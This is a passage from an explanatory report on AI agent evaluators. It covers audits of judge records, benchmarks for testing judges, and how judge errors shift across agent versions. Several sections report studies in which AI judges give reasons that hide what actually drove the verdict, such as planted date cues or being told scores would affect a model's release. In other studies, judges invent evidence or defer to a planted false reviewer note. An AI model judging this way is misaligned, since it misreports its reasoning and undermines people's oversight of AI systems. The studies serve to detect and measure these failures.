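An agent evaluator's reasons are in some ways easier to check than those of a fixed-context judge. A fixed-context judge may give one paragraph of reasons for a score, while an agent evaluator can give a separate finding for each criterion, quote its source and list tool calls that someone else can repeat. You et al. count such traceable evidence among the main advantages of agent evaluators. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate apps and websites, must list what is visible in the screenshots before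 assessing success. It can't count the tested agent's own thoughts as evidence unless the screen shows the same information.

However, the records can be too long to read. In the earlier cost example, ten checks involved reading a total of 500,000 tokens, as much text as several novels. Most people will therefore read a summary, and summaries tend to leave out doubts.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens. A sub-agent that can barely decide between two sources and one that is certain may both return "wrong date". The next model receives the same two words either way, with no sign that the uncertain verdict needs another check. A debate can lose a minority finding in a similar way. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the first model's internal state, which might help the next model but would be unreadable to a person.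 Having the sub-agent write down the conflicting source is more useful for an audit.

Wording can also weaken a finding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how well a restriction is preserved when one agent hands work to another. When the handoff put a deadline ahead of the restriction, a model that audited the handoffs found a loss in 28% of 120 cases. It found none when the restriction was passed on directly. These agents were doing work rather than judging it, but an evaluator's summary could similarly turn "this fault is disqualifying" into "one concern remains".

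A tidy record may also persuade people whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of 25 high school graduates a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. The participants couldn't easily check the answers, half of which were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
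|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, and only weakly, because each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept right answers more often but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Seeing arguments on both sides gave the most balanced result, which is a reason to have an evaluator record the best case against its verdict.

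Participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the full reasoning the least helpful. This is more worrying, because a different model wrote the argument after the AI had answered, so it could not have been how the AI got there.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Suppose an evaluator fails a program for having no tests. The program does have tests, but it crashes when the input is empty, so it deserved to fail. An accuracy score counts the verdict as correct. A developer who relied on the explanation would write more tests without fixing the crash, and the evaluator might pass the next program that crashes.

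Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, measured how often this happens. They published the collection in June 2026. It covers 185 trajectories of customer-support agents and 40 of coding agents. Fixed-context judges read each step, together with everything before it, and wrote a critique if they saw an error. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then gave every critique one of three labels:

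- **Spot on:** the step contains an error and the critique explains it correctly.
- **Poor reasoning:** the step contains an error but the explanation is wrong or inadequate.
- **Should not have flagged:** the step contains no error.

All three annotators labelled a first batch of 15 trajectories. Their agreement on this batch, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then divided up the remaining trajectories.

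Of the 1,131 critiques, 555 were spot on, 289 had poor reasoning and 287 should not have been raised. So when a judge found a real error, its explanation was inadequate about a third of the time (289 of 844). The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of each judge's critiques that were spot on. The last column also includes those with poor reasoning.

| Judge | Customer support | Coding | Both | Real error, any reasoning |
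|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning setting | 58% | 60% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning setting | 34% | 50% | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% | 43% | 60% | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives the best judge about 65% and 88%, slightly more than these counts support.)

More reasoning helped GPT-OSS considerably. Qwen3 was the most precise judge on customer support and the least precise on coding, though the coding figures are based on only 28 to 55 critiques per judge. Precision favours a judge that makes fewer critiques. GPT-OSS on its high setting produced 250 spot-on critiques, compared with 148 from Qwen3.

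Unlike the judges, the annotators could see how each trajectory ended, so some flags that looked reasonable at the time count as mistakes. They also read each critique before labelling it, and a persuasive one may have swayed them. They reviewed only the errors that judges had flagged, so *Counsel* provides no evidence about missed errors or judges' reasons for passing a step. It also tests whether a critique is sound, not whether the critique caused the verdict.

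### What stated reasoning leaves out

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which reviews research on faithfulness, notes that training models to give plausible explanations can make the explanations less faithful.

In the usual test, researchers plant a cue, such as a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), experiments in 2023 showed that written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact, and a 2025 study found that even models trained to reason at length rarely mention the hints that influence them.

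Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges that chose between two answers. They labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. Neither judge's reasons mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning a cue doesn't remove its influence.

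These are older models, and the researchers asked for only a brief reason, to be given after the choice. A language model writes in order, so a reason that comes after the choice can't have caused it.

Having a judge write its reasoning before its verdict does not ensure that the reasoning explains the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the model they were grading, for example that low scores would lead to its retraining. One judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before deciding. When told that high scores would lead to the graded model's release, it flagged 23% of borderline harmful answers as unsafe, down from 33%. This was the largest shift in the study, and most were much smaller. A keyword search of 4,560 of this judge's reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences.

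### A false note can override good evidence

In the most relevant study, *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges on five sets of tasks with known results. They gave each judge the trajectory and tools to access the finished environment, then added a false note to the prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, the note overturned 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the work because of the note.

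A panel of three models, one of which (Claude Opus 4.7) was also among the judges being tested, compared each overturned verdict with a run by the same judge without the note. The panel sorted the failures into three kinds:

- **Over-trust:** the judge reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. This accounted for 75% of the harmful reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6.
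- **Fabrication:** the judge invented evidence or a requirement that supported the note.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

The two smaller models' failures were spread more evenly over the three kinds. The Claude judges were slightly more likely to give in when they had taken more steps, so a long record was not a sign of independence. The reason may be that harder cases need more steps and also leave more room for doubt.

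Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each criterion barely helped. With Sonnet, the share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 18% to 16%. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share to 5%, but whoever wrote that instruction knew what kind of note to expect. The instruction also made the judge less likely to benefit from notes that happened to be right, which corrected 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake, since an expert's opinion can be useful evidence. But a judge that bases its verdict on that opinion should say so, rather than cite the database.

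In a separate test with Sonnet, a note worded as an assertion of a fault influenced the judge far more than one worded as a request to check for it. Developers who pass earlier reviews to a judge should therefore phrase them as questions.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports more success with a stricter procedure, in which judges wrote notes with quotations, could not change them afterwards, and scored from those notes alone. The judges compared pairs of equivalent summaries with false author labels. When the researchers corrected the labels, ordinary judges changed 75 to 85% of their verdicts, while judges with locked notes changed 5 to 22%. The locked-note judges usually called the summaries equal, which was correct but meant they had fewer preferences to reverse. All five judges were small open models, so stronger models may respond differently.

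### From answering questions to judging

Studies of question answering and of judging have found the same basic problem, as expected when the same models do both. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied question answering by giving 15 open models information about a user's views, for example on a local vote about resettling refugees. When the answers followed those views, the reasoning was less likely to mention this if the information had come from a tool than if it was in the user's message. The gap appeared in all 15 models and ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. An agent evaluator receives most of its evidence through tools, so its reasoning may omit influences more often than studies of hints in prompts suggest.

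These percentages don't apply to evaluators. Gema and colleagues asked questions of opinion, which let a model adopt the user's view without contradicting any fact. An evaluator given a narrow criterion and an FDA page is less able to do that. Planted cues are also unusually strong, so these studies don't show how often hidden influences decide verdicts in normal use.

Checking whether reasoning mentions a cue is also an imperfect test of its faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that judges sometimes mentioned an answer's citations in their reasons even when they called a tie, so noticing the citations had not made them prefer that answer.

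It is also unclear how much judges need their written reasons. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), asking 12 judges for reasons lowered their average F1 by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately and raised it by 1.4 points when they assessed all criteria together. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), weaker judges became less consistent on hard comparisons without written reasoning, while a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or became slightly more so. If a judge does equally well without writing reasons, the reasons it writes may have little to do with its verdict.

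### How to audit a record

Reading the reasoning is therefore not enough, but a developer can test a record in four steps.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tool calls | Whether the log reports the results accurately | Whether the evaluator understood or used them |
| Open the cited sources | Whether the evidence supports each finding | Whether the evaluator overlooked other evidence |
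| Remove or reverse a finding | Whether the verdict depends on it | Whether the finding or the verdict is right |
| Have a person check the item independently | Wrong verdicts and missing checks | What caused the verdict |

**Repeat the tool calls.** The developer should use a copy of the original environment and saved versions of web pages, since live pages change.

Opening the cited sources catches invented evidence and misread pages, such as the nominations that SAFE miscounted. It won't reveal a relevant source that the evaluator found and left out, a fault that *Time to REFLECT* deliberately inserts in its accuracy tests. The auditor should therefore also read some results that the evaluator did not cite. Using another model for this step is risky. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had previously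 called "definitely incorrect" after a plausible explanation was added. A model auditor should see the source and the claim without the evaluator's argument.

**Remove or reverse a finding.** The auditor changes one finding, repeats the final decision several times and counts how often the verdict changes. Some verdicts change by chance, so the auditor also needs a control. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), a study of judges that look at images, subtracts the rate of change after an irrelevant edit from the rate after a relevant one:

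$$\text{reliance} = r_{\text{relevant}} - r_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

Suppose the auditor tests the invented record above with 20 runs of each version. Correcting the date changes the verdict twice, and so does an irrelevant edit to the report's title, so the verdict's reliance on the date is 2/20 − 2/20 = 0. Deleting the line about the intern changes the verdict 17 times, so its reliance on that line is 17/20 − 2/20 = 0.75. The auditor should test such lines as well as the findings, because the cause of the verdict may be something the evaluator never listed as a reason.

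The edit has to remove every trace of the finding. If the auditor deletes "wrong date" from the summary but leaves the FDA page in the prompt, the model can find the error again. An agent may also find the same fact elsewhere if the auditor reruns the whole evaluation, so it is simpler to keep the record fixed and repeat only the last step. If software makes the final decision, the auditor should change the evidence and see whether the finding changes.

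How much tool results affect a model's answer varies widely between systems. In *CodeV* (2025), altering every tool result changed an image-reading agent's final answer only about 8 to 10% of the time, and changed other models' answers even less often. This suggests that a logged tool call may have little influence on the answer. In *ToolGate* (2026), a false report that an object was missing cut a model's probability of saying it could see the object from almost 1 to 0.14, which shows that relying heavily on a tool can be harmful when the tool is wrong.

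If the verdict doesn't change, the finding may still have mattered. A report with two disqualifying faults should fail even after someone corrects one of them, so the auditor should also try correcting both.

**A person should check the item independently**, reaching a verdict before opening the evaluator's record so that the record doesn't influence them. This is the best of the four steps for catching an evaluator that stopped too early, because the other three start from what it recorded. The sample should be random and include items that the evaluator passed. If a person checks 50 records and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

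## Testing the evaluator against known answers

A developer can audit one record to check whether one verdict is sound, but to find out how often an evaluator is right, they have to run it on items with known correct verdicts and count the mistakes. This is called meta-evaluation, and it is harder for an agent evaluator than for a fixed-context judge.

### Why the checker is hard to check

Reference labels are most expensive for the tasks where agents are most useful. Developers use an agent when a judgement requires long searches or running code, and whoever writes the labels has to do the same work. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would charge 1,200 USD to grade one PaperBench submission, so a test set of 100 submissions would cost 120,000 USD.

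An agent can also fail at more stages. It may plan the wrong checks, miss the right page, misread it or combine the findings badly. If each of five stages independently goes wrong on 3% of items, about 14% of evaluations contain a mistake ($1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$). The final verdict doesn't show which stage failed, and sometimes two mistakes cancel out.

An evaluator can give the same item a different verdict on a second run, because it may choose different searches or the pages it opens may have changed. Labels also go out of date. For example, "Foundayo costs less than either leading injection" stops being true if a rival undercuts it.

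A second model can't fully replace known answers as a check on an evaluator, because the two models may make the same errors. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors on one test. Suppose an evaluator and its checker are each wrong on 10% of items. At that correlation, the checker would repeat about 45% of the evaluator's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

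| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's errors in 1,000 items | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the checker repeats | 10 | 45 |
| Agreement between the two | 82% | 89% |

The worse checker agrees with the evaluator more often, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would choose it. Adding a third model to check the second has the same problem. At some point the developer has to test the evaluator against an answer key that does not depend on another model's judgment.

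### Experts, programs and planted errors

| Source of labels | Main advantage | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | They can judge almost any quality | They are expensive, disagree and overlook things |
| Program tests | They are cheap and give the same answer every time | They may reject good work that the programmer did not foresee |
| Planted errors | The tester knows what is wrong and where | The errors may be unlike those that occur naturally |

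Expert labels need checking too. A person who rechecked the evaluators in *Mind2Web 2* disagreed with them in 35 cases, and a later review attributed 27 of those disagreements to the person's errors. Grading programs can also be wrong, as when the one used for CORE-Bench rejected a correctly rounded number.

Planting errors avoids most of the labelling work, because testers don't have to find faults they created themselves. However, the undamaged copy may already contain a fault that nobody noticed. An evaluator that flags this fault is right, but the test counts a false alarm. Comparing each damaged item with its original reduces this problem, since both copies share any older faults.

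### REFLECT: small faults in research records

*Time to REFLECT*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Yale and IBM, uses such pairs to test judges of research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers collected existing records and reports and had a language model damage each one in one place. The edit had to be small and plausible and leave everything else unchanged. Two people with graduate-level training then checked that the damaged version had the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had added no other major fault.

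The result was 472 pairs covering 17 types of fault:

- **Reasoning (140 pairs).** In one case, an agent was collecting results on dark matter and should have moved on to a second experiment. In the damaged version, it searches again for the experiment it has already covered.
- **Tool use (132 pairs).** An agent might drop one of the user's conditions from a search, or credit a claim to a source that doesn't support it.
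- **Reports (200 pairs).** In one report, two citation numbers trade places. In another, "selenate" becomes "selenite", which is a different compound.

Fourteen models served as judges. In the main test, each judge saw the original and the damaged version separately and rated each on several qualities. The judge was correct only if the original's average rating was strictly higher. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs for six of the judges.

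| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

No judge reached 55% in any of the three groups, and none was best in all three. A tie counts as a miss, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right, where guessing would have got about 70, so it must have given most pairs equal ratings.

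Ties matter less when the ratings are used to choose the better of two records, because a coin toss would settle a tie correctly half the time. This would raise GPT-5.3-codex's 54.5% on tool use to at most 77%, which it would reach if all its misses were ties. When the ratings are used to detect a fault in a single record, failing to lower the rating for the fault is a real miss.

Some ties also seem reasonable. One planted fault changed "a system generally admits" to "a system generally admit", and a judge that marks the whole report out of five need not lower its mark for one missing letter.

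The researchers also showed judges both versions side by side, in both orders. They present these results in a chart of cost against accuracy, without a table of scores. Judges were most accurate when they compared the versions side by side and wrote out their reasoning, but these settings were also among the more expensive. In another test, judges had to pick the original from a group that included four to seven damaged versions. Accuracy fell, especially for records of the research process, where the judge had to compare several long trajectories.

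### Judging one step at a time

Four of the judges rated single steps or passages as well as whole records. With the same kind of rubric, their percentages of correct pairs were as follows.

| Judge | Reasoning: whole record | Reasoning: one step | Reports: whole report | Reports: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
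| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

Every judge did better on the smaller pieces, with or without a rubric. One fault has little effect on the rating of a long record but a large effect on the rating of a single step. But judges more easily noticed faults that depend on context, such as a passage that drifts off topic, when they saw the whole report.

Part of the gain comes from how the test was set up. The researchers gave the judge the step they had edited, so it didn't have to find that step. In normal use, an evaluator would have to rate every step, including the good ones, and the test doesn't measure how many good steps it would wrongly mark down.

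Rubrics helped all four judges evaluate reports, by up to 34 points. For reasoning records, the effect was mixed and sometimes negative. The researchers suggest that weaker judges struggle to read a long record while keeping several ratings separate.

None of the judges had tools, so the results don't measure how well agents evaluate. Tools should help with some of the faults. An agent could open the two sources whose numbers had been swapped, or look up which selenium compound the research concerned. But the repeated dark matter search is visible in the record itself, so an agent would have to notice it by reading, using the same kind of model that missed such faults here. Sanayei and colleagues' agent, SAURON, caught 97% of planted faults in a different set of tasks. The two results are hard to compare because whoever plants the faults also decides how hard they are to find.

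### AgentJudgeBench: a program as the answer key

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses labels produced by a program. The benchmark, which the software company ServiceNow published in August 2026, has 3,808 office tasks in which a model must call the right software tools in the right order. Five models attempted the tasks, and six judges, again without tools of their own, scored the attempts.

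The program compares each attempt with a known correct sequence and gives it four scores between 0 and 1: for choosing the right tools, supplying the right kinds of input, following the right order and covering the whole request. The judge gives the same four scores but may use only 0, 0.5 or 1. If $p_{r,m}$ is the program's score for attempt $r$ on measure $m$, and $\ell_{r,m}$ is the judge's, then over $N$ attempts

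$$\text{alignment} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{r=1}^{N} \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{4} \left(1 - |p_{r,m} - \ell_{r,m}|\right)$$

The tasks come in three levels of difficulty, and the harder versions word the request more vaguely but keep the same correct sequence. On the hardest level, when the judges couldn't see the correct sequence, all six had an alignment of 77% to 82%, although they ranged from a model with 20 billion parameters to the largest commercial models. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling that a larger model can't overcome.

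Alignment measures how close the judge's scores are to the program's on average, so an alignment of 80% does not mean that 80% of verdicts were right. A judge that gave every attempt 0.5 would have an alignment of at least 50%, because it could never be more than half a point off. A judge that gave every attempt full marks would have an alignment equal to the program's average score. If that average were 80%, the judge's alignment would fall inside the band even if it had not read the attempts.

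The formula also penalises some correct judgements. Suppose an employee asks for a laptop, and the expected sequence is to look up the employee, check the stock, check the budget and place the order. Checking the budget before the stock is equally acceptable, but the program compares the calls position by position and gives that attempt only 0.5 for order. A judge that sensibly gives it full marks on all four measures then gets an alignment of 87.5%. If an attempt covers three of the four calls, the program scores coverage at 0.75, which the judge isn't allowed to give. The scoring may therefore account for part of the ceiling.

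To check the program, the researchers had people score 120 of the hard attempts. The people agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, which is good, but a judge could still lose credit for a correct score when the program was wrong. The best judge also depended on whether the program's scores or the people's were used as the answer key. When the judges could see the correct sequence, QwQ-32B was closest to the program, but GPT-OSS-120B was closest to the people.

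As the tasks got harder, alignment fell 1.5 times as fast without the correct sequence as with it. But supplying the sequence lowered alignment for two of the strongest judges, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these judges relied on it too heavily, for example by treating harmless differences as errors. A developer who plans to supply reference answers should therefore test the judge with and without them.

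Having the judge write out its reasoning added at most 0.3 points, and changing the randomness of its output had a negligible effect. A more detailed rubric raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and tested model. The gain was smaller for a second combination, and on hard tasks the rubric made the results worse.

### TraderBench: the same answers, three judges

A score can depend heavily on which model gives it. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same set of GPT-5.2 answers to finance tasks.

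| Judge | Knowledge retrieval | Analytical reasoning | Options trading | Crypto trading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 55.2 |
| Difference between highest and lowest | 28.8 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

Changing the judge moved the score by 29 points on knowledge retrieval, which involves finding facts in company filings and market data. There were only 18 of these tasks, so 29 points is about five tasks. A fixed correction for leniency wouldn't solve the problem, because Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores on retrieval and GPT-5.2 gave the highest on reasoning. The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

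The crypto score hardly moved because a formula calculates it from the results of simulated trades, but a stable score can still reward the wrong thing. Seven of the 12 models tested scored nearly the same under every market condition, including some designed to mislead them. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded.

### When the experts disagree

For some tasks, no program can check the answer and experts disagree about it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

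At first, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. To get more reliable labels, Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each group of proposals alone, discuss their differences in pairs and then revise their scores. Some differences were real disagreements about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Keeping only the revised preferences that researchers felt strongly about raised agreement to 68%. This figure compares researchers from different discussion pairs, so one partner persuading the other would not have raised it.

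The final benchmark also requires the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. This leaves 92 pairs, on which estimated human agreement is 77%. A stricter estimate, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

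The human figure matters as much as the model's, because disagreement among experts limits how well any evaluator can score. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and each researcher finds it independently with probability $a$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.87$$

If a researcher's labels are right 87% of the time, an evaluator that was always right would match only 87% of them. A developer who doesn't know how often the experts agree might mistake the 13% mismatch for the evaluator's error rate.

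The 92 pairs were filtered to those on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference, so neither 60% nor 77% applies to an ordinary pair of proposals. An evaluator that will face close calls in use should also be tested on close calls, with several expert opinions recorded for each. If the experts split almost evenly, it is better to label the pair "undecided" than to use the choice of a one-vote majority.

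Events can sometimes settle questions that experts can't. *TasteVal (2026)* scores research judgement against the measured results of experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat its expert baseline. A developer could use the outcome of the forecast in the Foundayo report in a similar way, but would have to wait two years to learn it.

### Setting up a test

The labels should come from the task that the evaluator will do, because results carry over poorly from one kind of work to another. In *Counsel*, the judge that was most precise on customer support was the least precise on coding. A developer should take a random sample of current items and have people label them before those people see the evaluator's verdicts. The developer should also set some of the labels aside for the final test. If the developer uses all of them to improve the prompt, the final score will be too high.

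When the evaluator disagrees with a label, someone should recheck the item, since the label may be wrong. That person should also recheck a sample of the items where the evaluator and the label agree, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the evaluator's score but never lower it.

The test should report the false pass rate and the false fail rate separately. Google's guidance on model judges, as described by Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, warns that a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test items are good. It recommends measures that correct for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur if the judge gave the same number of passes at random:

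$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with people on 88% of answers. It passed 62% of them and people passed 72%, so the two would agree on 55% by chance (0.62 × 0.72 + 0.38 × 0.28). Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.73. A program that passed everything would agree with people on 72% of answers but have a kappa of 0.

The same guidance suggests comparing two different models to notice when an evaluator gets worse. The comparison can reveal a change in one of them, but not errors they share.

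### How many labels are enough

If an evaluator agrees with $n$ independent labels at a rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. If the evaluator agrees with 90% of the labels, the margin is about 6 percentage points with 100 labels and 3 with 400.

The error rates are less certain than this suggests, because each is calculated from only part of the sample. The legal judge accepted only 1 of 28 bad answers, but with so few to test on, its actual false pass rate could be as high as about 18%. An evaluator would have to reject about 300 bad items without accepting any before a developer could be 95% confident that its false pass rate is below 1%.

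If bad items are rare, the developer can add more of them to the test. The two error rates remain valid as long as the added items resemble the real ones. Agreement and precision depend on the share of bad items, so the developer has to recalculate them for the share that occurs in use.

Labels from the same report measure the evaluator's accuracy less reliably than the same number of labels from different reports, because the evaluator may misread one page and get a dozen related claims wrong at once. A set of 400 labels is therefore better drawn from many reports, with a few claims from each, than from ten reports with forty claims each.

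Two evaluators should judge the same items, and their comparison should focus on the items that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose the first scores 90 out of 100 and the second 86, with the first alone right on 8 items and the second alone right on 4. Two equally good evaluators would split those 12 items at least that unevenly about 39% of the time, so the four-point lead is weak evidence that the first is better.

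### Repeating runs and breaking one stage at a time

The developer should run the evaluator several times on each item, first with saved copies of its sources and then with the live web. Suppose the verdict changes between runs on 8% of items with saved pages and on 15% with the live web. The 8% measures the evaluator's own variation, and most of the increase to 15% probably comes from changes in the pages or search results. Five runs on 100 items still compare the evaluator with only 100 known answers, and the evaluator can make the same mistake in all five runs.

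A test of final verdicts doesn't show which stage needs repair. For that, the developer can give each stage correct input with one planted fault. For the Foundayo report, the tests might look like this:

| Stage | Planted fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The draft rubric leaves out insurers, although the client asked about them | Add the missing criterion |
| Searching | The first search result is a news story with the wrong approval date | Look for the FDA's own list |
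| Reading | The saved FDA page has a similar drug in the next row, with another date | Use the date for Foundayo |
| Missing evidence | The saved price list won't open | Record "not enough evidence" |
| Combining | Nine findings are passes and one critical finding is a fail | Fail the report |

Each test also needs an undamaged version, because an evaluator that adds a criterion to every rubric, even complete ones, would pass the planning test.

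Finally, the developer should score some trivial judges on the same labels: one that passes everything, one that fails everything and perhaps one that prefers longer items. This takes a few minutes and can change how good the evaluator's results look. In *AJ-Bench*, a judge that passed everything had a higher F1 than 9 of the 13 fixed-context judges. The developer should also score a plain fixed-context judge, since an agent that does no better isn't worth its extra cost. The developer should keep the whole test and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes, because any of these changes can alter the evaluator's error rates.

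## Using the verdicts to compare versions and train models

An evaluator that passed its test can still give misleading verdicts after the system it judges changes. The test measured how often the evaluator was wrong about one set of outputs. A new version of the system produces different outputs, and the evaluator may accept a larger share of the bad ones. This matters when a developer uses the verdicts to decide whether the new version is better than the old one, and it matters even more when the developer trains a model to get better verdicts.

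### The same judges on 35 coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) measured how a judge's errors change from one agent to the next. The study used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real problems reported by software users. All the submissions used the same simple framework, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. Program tests determine whether each patch (the agent's change to the code) solves the problem, so Li had reference labels for every agent on the same 250 problems.

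Three fixed-context judges read the problem and the patch but couldn't run anything. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so the main results exclude it. False pass rates varied greatly between agents.

| Judge | False pass rate: median | False pass rate: range over agents | False fail rate: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
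| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

Some of this variation could be because the agents failed on different problems, so Li compared failed patches for the same problem. The judges accepted those from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often. Li also found this pattern with eight agents built on another framework, OpenHands, though on the same 250 problems.

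The program tests could also be wrong, and some of the stronger agents' patches that failed them might be good. To check this, Li gave GPT-5.5 the official fix and the tests. Of 175 patches that had failed the tests but been accepted by most judges, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 41, and it did so no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. That is reassuring, although GPT-5.5 may share the judges' errors and no person has yet reviewed the patches.

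The cause is still unclear. Li tested whether the agent's closing description of its own work swayed judges, and found no measurable effect on false passes. Stronger models may write incorrect code that looks more correct.

### Eight upgrades that the tests could not establish

Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The program tests showed a clear improvement in nine pairs and no clear difference in the other eleven. With three judges, there were 60 comparisons to check against the tests. In eight of them, the verdicts showed a statistically clear improvement that the tests did not. In three others, the tests showed an improvement that the verdicts did not.

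One pair compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a later configuration that used more reasoning and a newer framework. The later configuration's success rate was 0.4 points lower on the tests, but 8.0 points higher according to GPT-5 mini's verdicts and 9.6 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol's.

In six of the eight cases, the new version scored higher on the tests, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the cases do not show that developers would have shipped eight worse agents. The count is also weak evidence that the judges' errors depended on the version, because simulated judges whose errors did not depend on it disagreed with the tests' conclusions more often (33% of comparisons) than the real judges did (18%).

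A judge with the same error rates for both versions makes real gains look smaller, because it mistakes some good work for bad and some bad work for good. These judges exaggerated the gains by an average of 2.8 points, which suggests that their error rates differed between versions. They still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, but a developer who trusted the overall ranking could be misled about the two versions being compared for a release.

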